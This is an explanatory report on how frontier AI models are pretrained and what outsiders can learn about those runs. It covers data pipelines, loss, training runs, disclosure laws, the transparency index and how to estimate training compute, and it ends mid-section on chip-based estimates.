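# Pretraining of frontier AI models: its cost, its secrecy and what outsiders can find out

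## How pretraining works and what records it leaves

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training a large language model. The developer trains the model to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers, computer code and other text. A later stage, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Most of the raw ability is in place by then. The K2 Team, in *K2-Horizon* (2026), credits pretraining with most of its models' knowledge and general command of language. This makes models harder to judge from outside the company, because the abilities form in a data centre over weeks or months, before regulators or independent researchers have anything to test. When they do get to test a model, the developer has already trained it further.

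A few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow a run from beginning to end. One is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's model of 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. It was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the units of text (often a word or part of one) that a model processes and predicts. The run took about 47 days on 512 and later 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Olmo 3 is small by the standards of 2026. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) in Abu Dhabi trained a flagship model more than ten times that size, and its logs are a better guide to what goes wrong in a big run. Frontier companies probably go through the same steps in much the same order, though they may divide their effort among them quite differently.

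### Collecting, filtering and mixing the data

Pretraining data is mostly web text collected by crawlers, programs that follow links and save the pages they find. Open developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. For *K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of K2-Horizon, the K2 Team extracted the text from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. It then identified the language, filtered pages by URL, cleaned the remaining text line by line, and removed low-quality documents and personal information. Finally, it removed duplicates across the whole collection. This left about 6.4 billion documents, containing about 3.5 trillion words.

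Deduplication matters because the same page turns up in many snapshots, and a page that appears ninety times in the data counts ninety times in training. Once the duplicates are gone, developers repeat only the documents they choose to. Ettinger and colleagues had about 9 trillion cleaned tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. Their final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens repeats some of the better documents.

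Developers use software to rate the documents. The K2-Horizon team ran three classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents and sorted each document into one of 20 buckets by its highest score, so a high score from any one classifier was enough to put it in a high bucket. The top bucket held 980 billion of the 6.75 trillion tokens. Choices like this determine much of what a model will know, and someone who has only the finished model cannot see what the developer discarded.

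The web is no longer the only source of training text. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train K2-Horizon are synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B generated solutions to a collection of about 250 million maths problems, and the K2 Team trained on the reasoning as well as the answers. The team did not check the answers, arguing that a solution with a wrong ending still contains thousands of tokens of sound steps and notation, which a strict filter would discard. That may well be right. The resulting models do well on maths tests, but overall scores do not isolate the effect of leaving the errors in.

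Synthetic text also reflects the habits of the model that wrote it. When GPT-OSS wrote programming tasks for the team, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", which the team then had to strip out. Most of the maths problems with the longest solutions, which the team had expected to be the hardest, were about whether a large number was prime or what its factors were. The team found this by reading samples of the data, which it ranks among its most valuable practices.

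Benchmark questions circulate on the web and end up in training data, where a model can learn the answers, making its test scores less trustworthy. The K2 Team searched its corpus for these questions and removed 88,625 documents. About 85% of the matches came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The search requires access to the training data, and the team concedes that it misses paraphrased or translated questions.

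### Tokens and loss

Before training starts, the developer needs a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Developers usually build one by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the most frequent adjacent pair until the list of tokens reaches a set length. The K2 Team built its list of 250,624 tokens from about 25 gigabytes of sample text. Nearly a quarter of the sample was Arabic because the team wanted the model to handle Arabic well. The team also added Python and JSON (a data format) after a first version of the tokenizer cut them into too many pieces.

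A tokenizer therefore tells outsiders a little about the developer's plans. They can often get the file, since nobody can run a downloaded model without it. But it can mislead them. Ettinger and colleagues reused the tokenizer from an earlier Olmo model, whose builders had derived it from OpenAI's cl100k, so a study of Olmo's token list would mostly reveal OpenAI's choices.

The model predicts each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is "The ship tied up in the" and the next token is "port". The model might give 0.50 to "harbour", 0.30 to "port", 0.05 to "dock" and the remaining 0.15 to all the other tokens. The loss for this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, so it is −ln(0.30) = 1.20. If the model had given "port" a probability of 0.60, the loss would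 be 0.51, and if it had given it only 0.01, the loss would be 4.61. The probability given to "harbour" affects the loss only by reducing what is left for "port".

Over a longer text, the loss is the average:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If the next two tokens in the example had probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50, their losses would be 0.11 and 0.69, and the loss for all three tokens would be 0.67. Some developers call the same quantity log-perplexity.

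In the last 2,000 steps of the first phase of pretraining, the flagship's loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.41 for the right token. By comparison, a model that assigned equal probability to every token in K2-Horizon's vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4.

Loss depends partly on the text a model is predicting, so two loss figures are comparable only if the text is similar. When the K2 Team changed the flagship's data mix about halfway through training, the loss jumped from 0.88 to 1.10, and 8 trillion tokens later it was still at 0.98. The loss rose because the new mix held more web text, which is harder to predict, so the rise doesn't show that the model got worse. Loss also depends on the tokenizer, so both teams also measure it in bits per byte of text, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable. The same limits apply to the loss figures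 that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

### Small experiments

A full run costs too much to repeat, so developers work out the recipe on models small enough to train many times. Ettinger and colleagues developed the recipe for Olmo 3 on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and they based their data decisions on experiments with models of at most 1 billion parameters, trained on at most 100 billion tokens. Models that small score no better than chance on many maths and coding exams, so their scores are no use for choosing between two datasets. The team instead measured how much probability a small model gives to the correct written answer, which can rise long before the model gets any answers right.

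Some findings carry over to larger models by formula. In the K2 Team's trials the best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters N:

best learning rate ∝ N^(−1/2)

The team used this rule for all its models, from the smallest to the flagship. It had less evidence for other choices. For example, it halved the flagship's planned batch size (the amount of text per adjustment) after trials on three small models. The smaller batch had lowered the loss on held-out text by 1.1% and 0.4% in two of them and raised it by 0.1% in the third.

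The hardest decision was the data mix. The team compared a web-heavy mix, a maths-heavy mix and one with a large share of instruction-style data, such as questions with model answers. It first trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on each. The instruction-heavy mix scored highest, averaging 40.5 over 13 benchmarks against 36.6 for the web-heavy one. The team then trained 33 more models per mix, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters, and fitted scaling laws to them (formulas that relate loss to model size and amount of data). It used these to project the scores of a model with 31 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. In these projections the web-heavy mix came out ahead, with 57.4 against 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one.

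The team followed the projection, which extrapolates far beyond the fit, to a model about 20 times larger than the largest one in it and 340 times as much data. Confirming it would have required training a second large model on the rejected mix, an expense the method is meant to avoid.

### The main run

The training run repeats one step. The chips pass a batch of text through the model and compute the loss. They work out whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the loss, then adjust all the parameters at once. Olmo's batches held about 8 million tokens, so its 5.5 trillion tokens took more than 600,000 steps.

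Developers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. Olmo's pretraining took about 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most of their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. K2-Horizon's flagship has 192 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token, plus one that is always on. According to its model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, it "stores 375B parameters and runs 23B per token". The arithmetic per token depends on the 23 billion active parameters, while the model's memory use depends on all 375 billion.

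A model's total number of parameters seems to affect how much it remembers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The smaller one scores well below the larger on tests of knowledge, though it beat the previous best open model on code and maths reasoning. The developers attribute the gap in knowledge to the larger model's capacity to retain more from pretraining. They did not vary size alone, so this is an explanation after the fact, but it fits the common view that a model needs more parameters to store more facts.

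A model of this size cannot fit on one chip. At four bytes each, 375 billion parameters take up 1.5 terabytes, and each Nvidia H200 chip in the K2 Team's cluster has 141 gigabytes of memory. The team split the layers across the eight chips of each server and spread the stored parameters over all the servers, while each server worked on its own share of the batch. The servers have to combine their results at every step before any of them can continue, so the chips need very fast links, and one faulty machine can delay all the others.

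Figures from Ettinger and colleagues give a good idea of how much time a run loses to crashes, restarts and other engineering problems. Their software processed 1,960 tokens per second on each chip, using about 41% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, a share known as utilisation. The run spent 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. At the stated speed, the cluster would have processed about 6.9 trillion tokens in that time. It processed 5.5 trillion, so these problems took up roughly a fifth of the run.

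Frontier training runs last longer than Olmo's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because chips and methods improve so fast that beyond this point a developer gains more by starting later than by training longer. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit in about 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029.

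Every long run hits problems, so the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, at short intervals (about every 250 steps for K2-Horizon). After a crash, the run resumes from the latest one. Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss, are more troublesome and can ruin a model if nobody intervenes. Near step 199,555 of the K2 flagship's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, which is worse than random guessing. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss jumped again. Of six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared later. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before going back to step 200,000 solved the problem.

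The team rolled the flagship back 40 times in all, once by 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. The flagship's official pretraining total of 15.1 trillion tokens excludes the discarded training. An outsider who computes FLOP from parameters and tokens will therefore somewhat underestimate the compute the developer used, and can't detect the difference from the finished model.

### The final phase and the handover

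Towards the end of pretraining, developers switch to a smaller amount of better and more specialised text, a stage both teams call mid-training. The task is still next-token prediction, and Ettinger and colleagues include this stage in their 47 days of pretraining. They trained two copies of Olmo in parallel, each on 512 chips, using 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code, questions with answers, and instructions, and then merged the two. That took a day and a half. They spent one more day training on long documents to extend the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at once) from about 8,000 to 65,000 tokens.

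K2-Horizon's mid-training was much larger, at 1.9 trillion tokens in four stages, and it extended the context to 512,000 tokens. Between the end of the first stage and the end of the fourth, the flagship model's score rose from 70.7 to 84.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 81.3 to 92.5 on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The last three stages used about 5% of all the tokens the model had seen. Total compute is a poor guide to gains like these, which seem to depend heavily on which text the model sees last.

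The loss curve doesn't show every problem either. During mid-training, the MMLU-Pro score of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model fell by about 28 points without any spike in the loss, and the score had recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested. A reviewer who tested only the bad checkpoint would have badly misjudged the model.

Pretraining produces the base model, which is the model before post-training. Base models are becoming less like the plain text predictors their name suggests. Both teams put instructions and worked reasoning into mid-training, and the K2 Team added records of models using tools. It warns that this gives its own checkpoints an advantage over other base models. A company's figure for "pretraining" may or may not include mid-training, so it is worth checking.

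Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. For Olmo, this took about nine days. The team trained the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it based on how well it scores. A further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips produced a later version. Outsiders seldom get access to the base model. Even a developer that releases its finished model for anyone to download may withhold the base model, as Alibaba did with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.

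### The traces

A run like this produces a large internal record. The K2 Team's release lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and the logs of 58 training runs. Companies with closed models must hold similar records, but they keep them private. Announcements of openness also need checking. MBZUAI (2026), the university that houses IFM, launched K2-Horizon on 3 September as fully open, including its training data and code, but IFM's model card listed only the final checkpoint as released and the rest as still to come. The team's technical report lists all of it as public.

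Without the developer's help, outsiders can mostly learn only about quantities, such as the number of chips, the electricity used and the money spent. Even these are hard to attribute to one model. The K2 Team's cluster runs other jobs too, so a meter on the building would not show when pretraining began. A thousand H200 chips, at up to 700 watts each, draw up to about 0.7 megawatts before cooling, and a run of Olmo's size would not stand out in the power use of an ordinary data centre. A frontier run is harder to hide, but its power use still doesn't show what data the model was trained on.

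| Step | Trace | Who can see it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Requests in web server logs | Site owners and their hosting firms | That a crawler fetched a page, though not that the page went into training |
| Licensing data | Contracts and payments | The two parties; a court, if they end up in one | Which collections the developer was free to use |
| Filtering and mixing | Code, quality scores, rejected documents, final shares | The developer's staff; anyone, for open releases such as Olmo 3 | What went in and what stayed out |
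| Building the tokenizer | The tokenizer file | Anyone, for downloadable models; for closed ones, only if the developer publishes it | Languages and formats that its builder planned for, who may be another company |
| Small experiments | Run logs and fitted scaling laws | The developer's staff; a cloud provider sees the chip hours but not their purpose | How the developer chose its recipe, and how much computing went on work that never shipped |
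| Preparing the main run | Chip orders, building permits, grid connections | Suppliers, local authorities and utilities; the public in part | An upper limit on the computing power available |
| Main run, from outside | Power use | The data-centre operator and the utility | That chips are busy, though not with what |
| Main run, from inside | Loss curve, checkpoints, record of restarts and rollbacks | The developer's staff; anyone, for open releases | How training went, including the discarded work |
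| Mid-training and post-training | Behaviour of the released model | Anyone with access to it | Hints about the data, mixed up with the effects of post-training |
| All steps together | Company filings on spending | Investors, and the public where a company is listed | Total spending, seldom broken down by model |

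## What developers publish about training and what the law makes them publish

Most of these traces stay inside the company. The public sees what the developer chooses to publish, plus a little that the law now requires. The main document is the technical report or system card released with the model. A technical report describes how the developer built the model, while a system card mostly covers how it behaved in tests. Anyone can also find a downloadable model's parameter count from its files.

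Since August 2025 the European Union has required a public summary of a model's training data, and since January 2026 California has required a similar statement. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* that the EU summaries have no single registry and each company posts its own, so readers need to look on the developer's website. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 models from 2025 and earlier, with one report per company. For any figure, it is worth checking which version of the model it describes and whether it also covers post-training.

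### From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used to publish most of the details of how it trained its models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), the paper on GPT-3, gave the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, the compute, and the share of each of five text collections in the training mix. Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 60%, pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22%, and Wikipedia made up 3%. The rest came from two collections of books, called Books1 and Books2, which the paper did not identify even though they were the data most likely to raise copyright issues.

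Three years later OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) without disclosing the model's size, hardware, compute, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It has not resumed publishing these details for its flagship models. The launch post for its newest ones, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with test scores and prices.

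Figures occasionally become public. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the launch. Calculating the training compute from that number would also require the type of chip, the length of the run and the utilisation.

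Anthropic describes its training data in much the same few sentences each time. *Claude Fable 5*, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (which share parameters but have different safeguards), lists a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also says that Anthropic removed duplicates and used classifiers, and it names the company's web crawler. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi found no meaningful difference between the training section of the next card and those of earlier cards. The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers the subject in about a page.

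The table compares these two closed models with GPT-3 and two open ones. The compute row uses only published figures and the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Olmo 3 (2025) | K2-Horizon flagship (2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 32 billion | 375 billion, of which 23 billion active | Undisclosed | None in the EU summary |
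| Pretraining tokens | 300 billion | 5.5 trillion | 15.1 trillion | Undisclosed | "More than 10 trillion" of text, with post-training data |
| Compute | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No basis for calculating it | No basis for calculating it |
| Data sources | Five collections with their shares, two of them unidentified | Documented in full | Described in detail | Broad categories and the name of a crawler | Common Crawl, a crawler and three OpenAI models by name; otherwise broad categories |

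OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as the latest collection date for Astra's data, less than a month before Astra's release. Data that recent probably went into post-training, so the date is weak evidence of when pretraining ended.

The missing details also matter for safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor (more likely to stay within what its users have authorised) and attributes the improvements partly to the composition of the pretraining data. To check that claim, an outsider would need to know the composition of both models' pretraining data.

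Downloadable models are better documented, though mostly on size and architecture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI calls for. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's latest AI Index, most developers release their models without their training code.

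### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best source for comparing companies is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model (such as data, compute and cost), 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards.

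The team assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025. It asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two team members independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort each company put into the exercise.

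IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024.

That fall is hard to interpret because both the indicators and the companies changed. Of the 100 indicators, nine stayed the same, 36 were adapted from older ones and 55 were new. Many also became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Four companies were new to the index and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The other nine averaged about 49 in 2025, so leaving out the newcomers removes roughly half of the drop from 58.

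Some companies did become more secretive, whatever the criteria. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but withheld it in 2025. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, and the index's team wrote in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated the 2025 edition of the index as the latest.

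The total is a poor guide to what a company publishes about pretraining, because a point for terms of use counts as much as a point for training compute. Anthropic scored above average overall but earned only three of the 34 points for what goes into a model. The next table shows the points in the four areas most relevant to pretraining.

| Company and model | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) | Model information (of 4) |
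|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 7 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"Data properties" covers the size of the dataset, its languages and subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether someone else could rebuild it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero here. The other five disclosed the size of their data: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer, which sells models to businesses. Only IBM named the sources it had licensed, although the press has reported many licensing deals by other companies.

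The only fact about compute that most companies disclosed was who owned the chips. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used, and only they disclosed what the model cost to build. Wan and colleagues point out that companies were most secretive about the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, probably used the most compute. DeepSeek disclosed more about compute than any other well-known developer, giving its hardware, the length of the run, the compute provider and how compute was divided among its teams.

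No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reported scores. The K2 Team searched its own corpus for benchmark questions, which shows that a developer can at least begin to check for overlap.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the widest duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the EU identifies mainly by a compute threshold, must also assess risks and report serious incidents.

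The summary is the only public account of the training data that the law requires. The technical documentation is much more informative, since it has to include the number of parameters, the training method, the origin of the data, the compute and the energy used. But it goes to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that oversees these models) and to national authorities, and only when they request it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that companies meet most of the Act's other duties through confidential channels. European officials can therefore obtain a figure for a model's training compute that researchers and journalists cannot.

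Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, using a template from the AI Office. The Commission has described the aim of this summary in two different ways. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, reports the Commission's promise of a "comprehensive overview" of the data behind a model. The Commission's page for the template, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), gives the aim as a "common minimal baseline". The summaries companies have produced are closer to the minimal baseline.

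The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while older models have until August 2027. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin marked that date with a review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The 20 missing summaries suggest that many providers had not treated the duty as binding in its first year. None of the companies that had published summaries named the websites they crawled, although the form has a field for them.

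California's AB 2013 comes nearest to the EU summary. It has applied since January 2026 and makes developers of generative AI post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The required items include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number of data points, for which a range will do;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed any of it;
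- when the developer collected it, and whether it used synthetic data.

As written, the items on owners and copyright require more than the EU form does. But the term "high-level" gives a company wide discretion over how much detail to disclose, and the statute sets no penalty of its own.

California's other law, SB 53, also took effect in January 2026 and is about safety. Large frontier developers have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments. It need not include the model's size, data or compute, although whether the law covers a developer depends on compute. New York's RAISE Act, which comes into force on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach, so outsiders will learn little about pretraining from either law.

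### One summary, line by line

The EU summaries are the main new source on training data. One example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is seven pages long and dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model reached the EU market.

OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which suggests a new pretraining run. The company adds that the description applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If OpenAI counts GPT-6.2 Astra as one of these releases, it will not publish a new summary for that model.

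The form offers three bands for the amount of training text, and OpenAI ticked the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so the largest dataset in it could be ten thousand times the size of the smallest. Olmo 3 would fall in the middle band. K2-Horizon would fall in the top band with Astra, as would any model trained on ten times as much text. OpenAI also ticked the highest band for images (more than a billion) and for audio and video (more than a million hours each). The figures cover all training data, so they don't separate pretraining from later training.

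**Public datasets.** OpenAI ticked text, images, video and audio, but named only one dataset, Common Crawl, as a source of text. Common Crawl publishes new snapshots regularly, and OpenAI doesn't say which ones it used or how it filtered them. AIAL criticizes the summaries in general for this, because nobody can work out which pages were in the data without the date of the crawl.

**Licensed and private data.** OpenAI ticked "Other" when asked whether it had signed commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. It wrote that it enters into "broad partnerships" that may include access to archives, but it named no partner. It also confirmed that it had obtained private datasets from other third parties. It said these cover "a diverse set of domains and contexts", which is too general to identify the data.

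**Crawled websites.** OpenAI designed its crawler, GPTBot, to respect robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner can tell crawlers to stay away. The collection period runs from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so somebody else presumably collected the earliest pages, and the company doesn't say who. OpenAI filled the field for the most relevant domain names with types of site instead, such as patent repositories, legal and government resources, and "community and general-interest sites". A forum's owner can't tell from this whether OpenAI crawled their site.

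**User data.** OpenAI said it did not use people's interactions with the model itself but did use interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Someone who read only the first part of that answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI used no user data.

The entry on synthetic data is the most informative. OpenAI generated training data with models including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, and also used specialised models of its own and from third parties. It doesn't give the amount, so outsiders can't tell whether synthetic text was a small supplement to the web pages or, as with K2-Horizon, a large part of the training data.

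OpenAI writes that its measures to filter illegal content from its training data "may include" keyword rules and classifiers. It also uses the US government's list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when it decides which sites to exclude. Readers can't tell from either statement whether OpenAI removed any particular material.

The few facts in the summary would not help anyone estimate the model's compute, its cost or its data mix. This is partly because the form has no fields for the model's size, its compute or the share of each source. OpenAI also chose to leave out the domain names, as did every other provider that AIAL assessed.

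This summary still tells the public more than OpenAI used to disclose. In the 2025 transparency index, OpenAI satisfied one of the 12 indicators on acquiring data. On a generous reading, the summary would satisfy about four: the methods of acquisition, the crawler and its opt-out rule, the products that supply user data, and the models that write synthetic data. The change is clearer at xAI, which satisfied none of the 12 for Grok 3 but has since published an EU summary for Grok 4.5. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives each summary two grades. xAI's received two Cs, and OpenAI's received a C+ and a D+. The law seems to have brought xAI, the most secretive company, up to about the same low level of disclosure as the rest.

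### The reasons for secrecy

Copyright is probably the main reason developers keep quiet about their data. A list of crawled websites would identify potential claimants, and the sums can be large. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single case brought by authors. Wan and colleagues also count litigation among the causes of secrecy. The motive is understandable, but it means withholding information because it could lead people to sue over the use of their work, and one purpose of the EU summary was to help rightsholders use their rights. AIAL makes a related complaint that Mistral and other companies leave out even the name of their crawler, which a site's owner needs in order to tell when it visits. Copyright also doesn't explain why companies withhold compute figures, because the amount of compute used is not subject to copyright.

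Competition could explain both. Companies have put so much money into chips that they may see their computing power as an advantage worth hiding. The recipe is valuable too, because a rival that could read it could skip small experiments like the K2 Team's. xAI made a similar argument when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It claimed that the required disclosures would take its property without compensation, by destroying the value of its trade secrets, and would compel it to speak.

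People who doubt that disclosure harms a company usually cite IBM, which earned all 34 of the index's points for what goes into a model and is still in business. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide spread of scores that companies mostly choose to be secretive. But IBM's example is limited, because the cost figures it published were for a model of 8 billion parameters, far from the frontier, so it had less to protect. A better argument for disclosure is that exact data shares and filtering code would help a competitor, but the number of tokens or FLOP would mostly reveal how much the developer had spent. xAI's own EU filing also suggests that a company can complete a high-level summary without revealing much about its trade secrets.

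OpenAI gave security as one reason for withholding the details of GPT-4, and Anthropic and Google have used it to justify withholding some information from the index. The argument has some merit, because an attacker with a list of the sites that a developer crawls most would know where to plant text for the next model to learn from, and a full account of the filters would help the attacker get that text through. However, an attacker can already guess that large public sites are in the data. Companies also seem able to discuss security when they want to. Wan and colleagues note that both Anthropic and Google disclosed how they protect their models against theft, even though one might have expected them to be especially guarded about that.

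The last reason is more specific to AI. Some developers think the technology is moving too fast for safety and don't want to help others go faster. In a passage from the Fable 5 system card that a commenter quotes in Hacker News' *System Card*, Anthropic says it limits the help its model gives with frontier AI development, including building pretraining pipelines, to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate" its terms. A company that limits this help for paying customers is unlikely to publish the same know-how in a report.

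This is a fair argument for withholding methods. It is weaker for withholding totals, which don't show anyone how to train a model, although news of a very large run might push competitors into a larger one. The arguments from competition, security and speed all lose most of their force against confidential disclosure, because a regulator that receives the compute, data sources and parameter count under the AI Act doesn't pass them on to rivals or attackers. Confidential disclosure is useful only if the AI Office requests the documents, has staff who can judge them, and acts on what it finds.

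## Estimating how much computation a training run used

European officials can ask a company how much compute it used to train a model, but everyone else has to estimate it. If the developer has published the number of active parameters and training tokens, a simple calculation from them is usually within 10 or 20% of the true figure. An estimate from the number of chips and the length of the run is rougher, perhaps off by a factor of two. For most closed frontier models, outsiders have none of these figures, and their estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of five.

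Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the main public database of these estimates, explains the database's three grades of confidence. Epoch AI is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one, and a factor of about 31 of a "Speculative" one. A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore has a 90% range from about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train a good open model, to about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

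### Counting the operations

The most reliable method is the rule used earlier for Olmo 3:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

A training run uses about 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives the 6 by counting the operations.

To predict a token, the chips run the text through the model's layers, a step called the forward pass. For each parameter, they multiply one incoming number by the parameter and add the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the chips work out how to change the parameters. This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass. One finds how much a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The other finds how much a small change in each layer's input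 would alter the loss, which the layer before needs for its own calculation. Together they add 4 FLOP, for a total of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The chips adjust the parameters only once per batch of several million tokens, so that step adds almost nothing.

Take Kimi K2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens:

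6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) = 2.98 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is nearly three times as much as Olmo 3 used and about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

D is the number of tokens processed, so a document that the developer repeats four times counts four times. Using the size of the dataset instead gives too low a figure if the developer repeats its better documents.

The rule also leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with the tokens before it, a step called attention, because the parameter count doesn't capture it. These comparisons take more work the longer the text is. The omission is small for pretraining on texts of a few thousand tokens, but it grows when a developer extends the context to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

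Reinforcement learning requires a separate calculation. The model first generates its attempts, which takes only forward passes and uses 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Training on those attempts uses the usual 6, so the total is about 8 per token, or 2 if the developer discards the attempt. Developers rarely publish the number of tokens in this stage, so most calculations with this rule cover pretraining alone.

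### Counting the chips and the time

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

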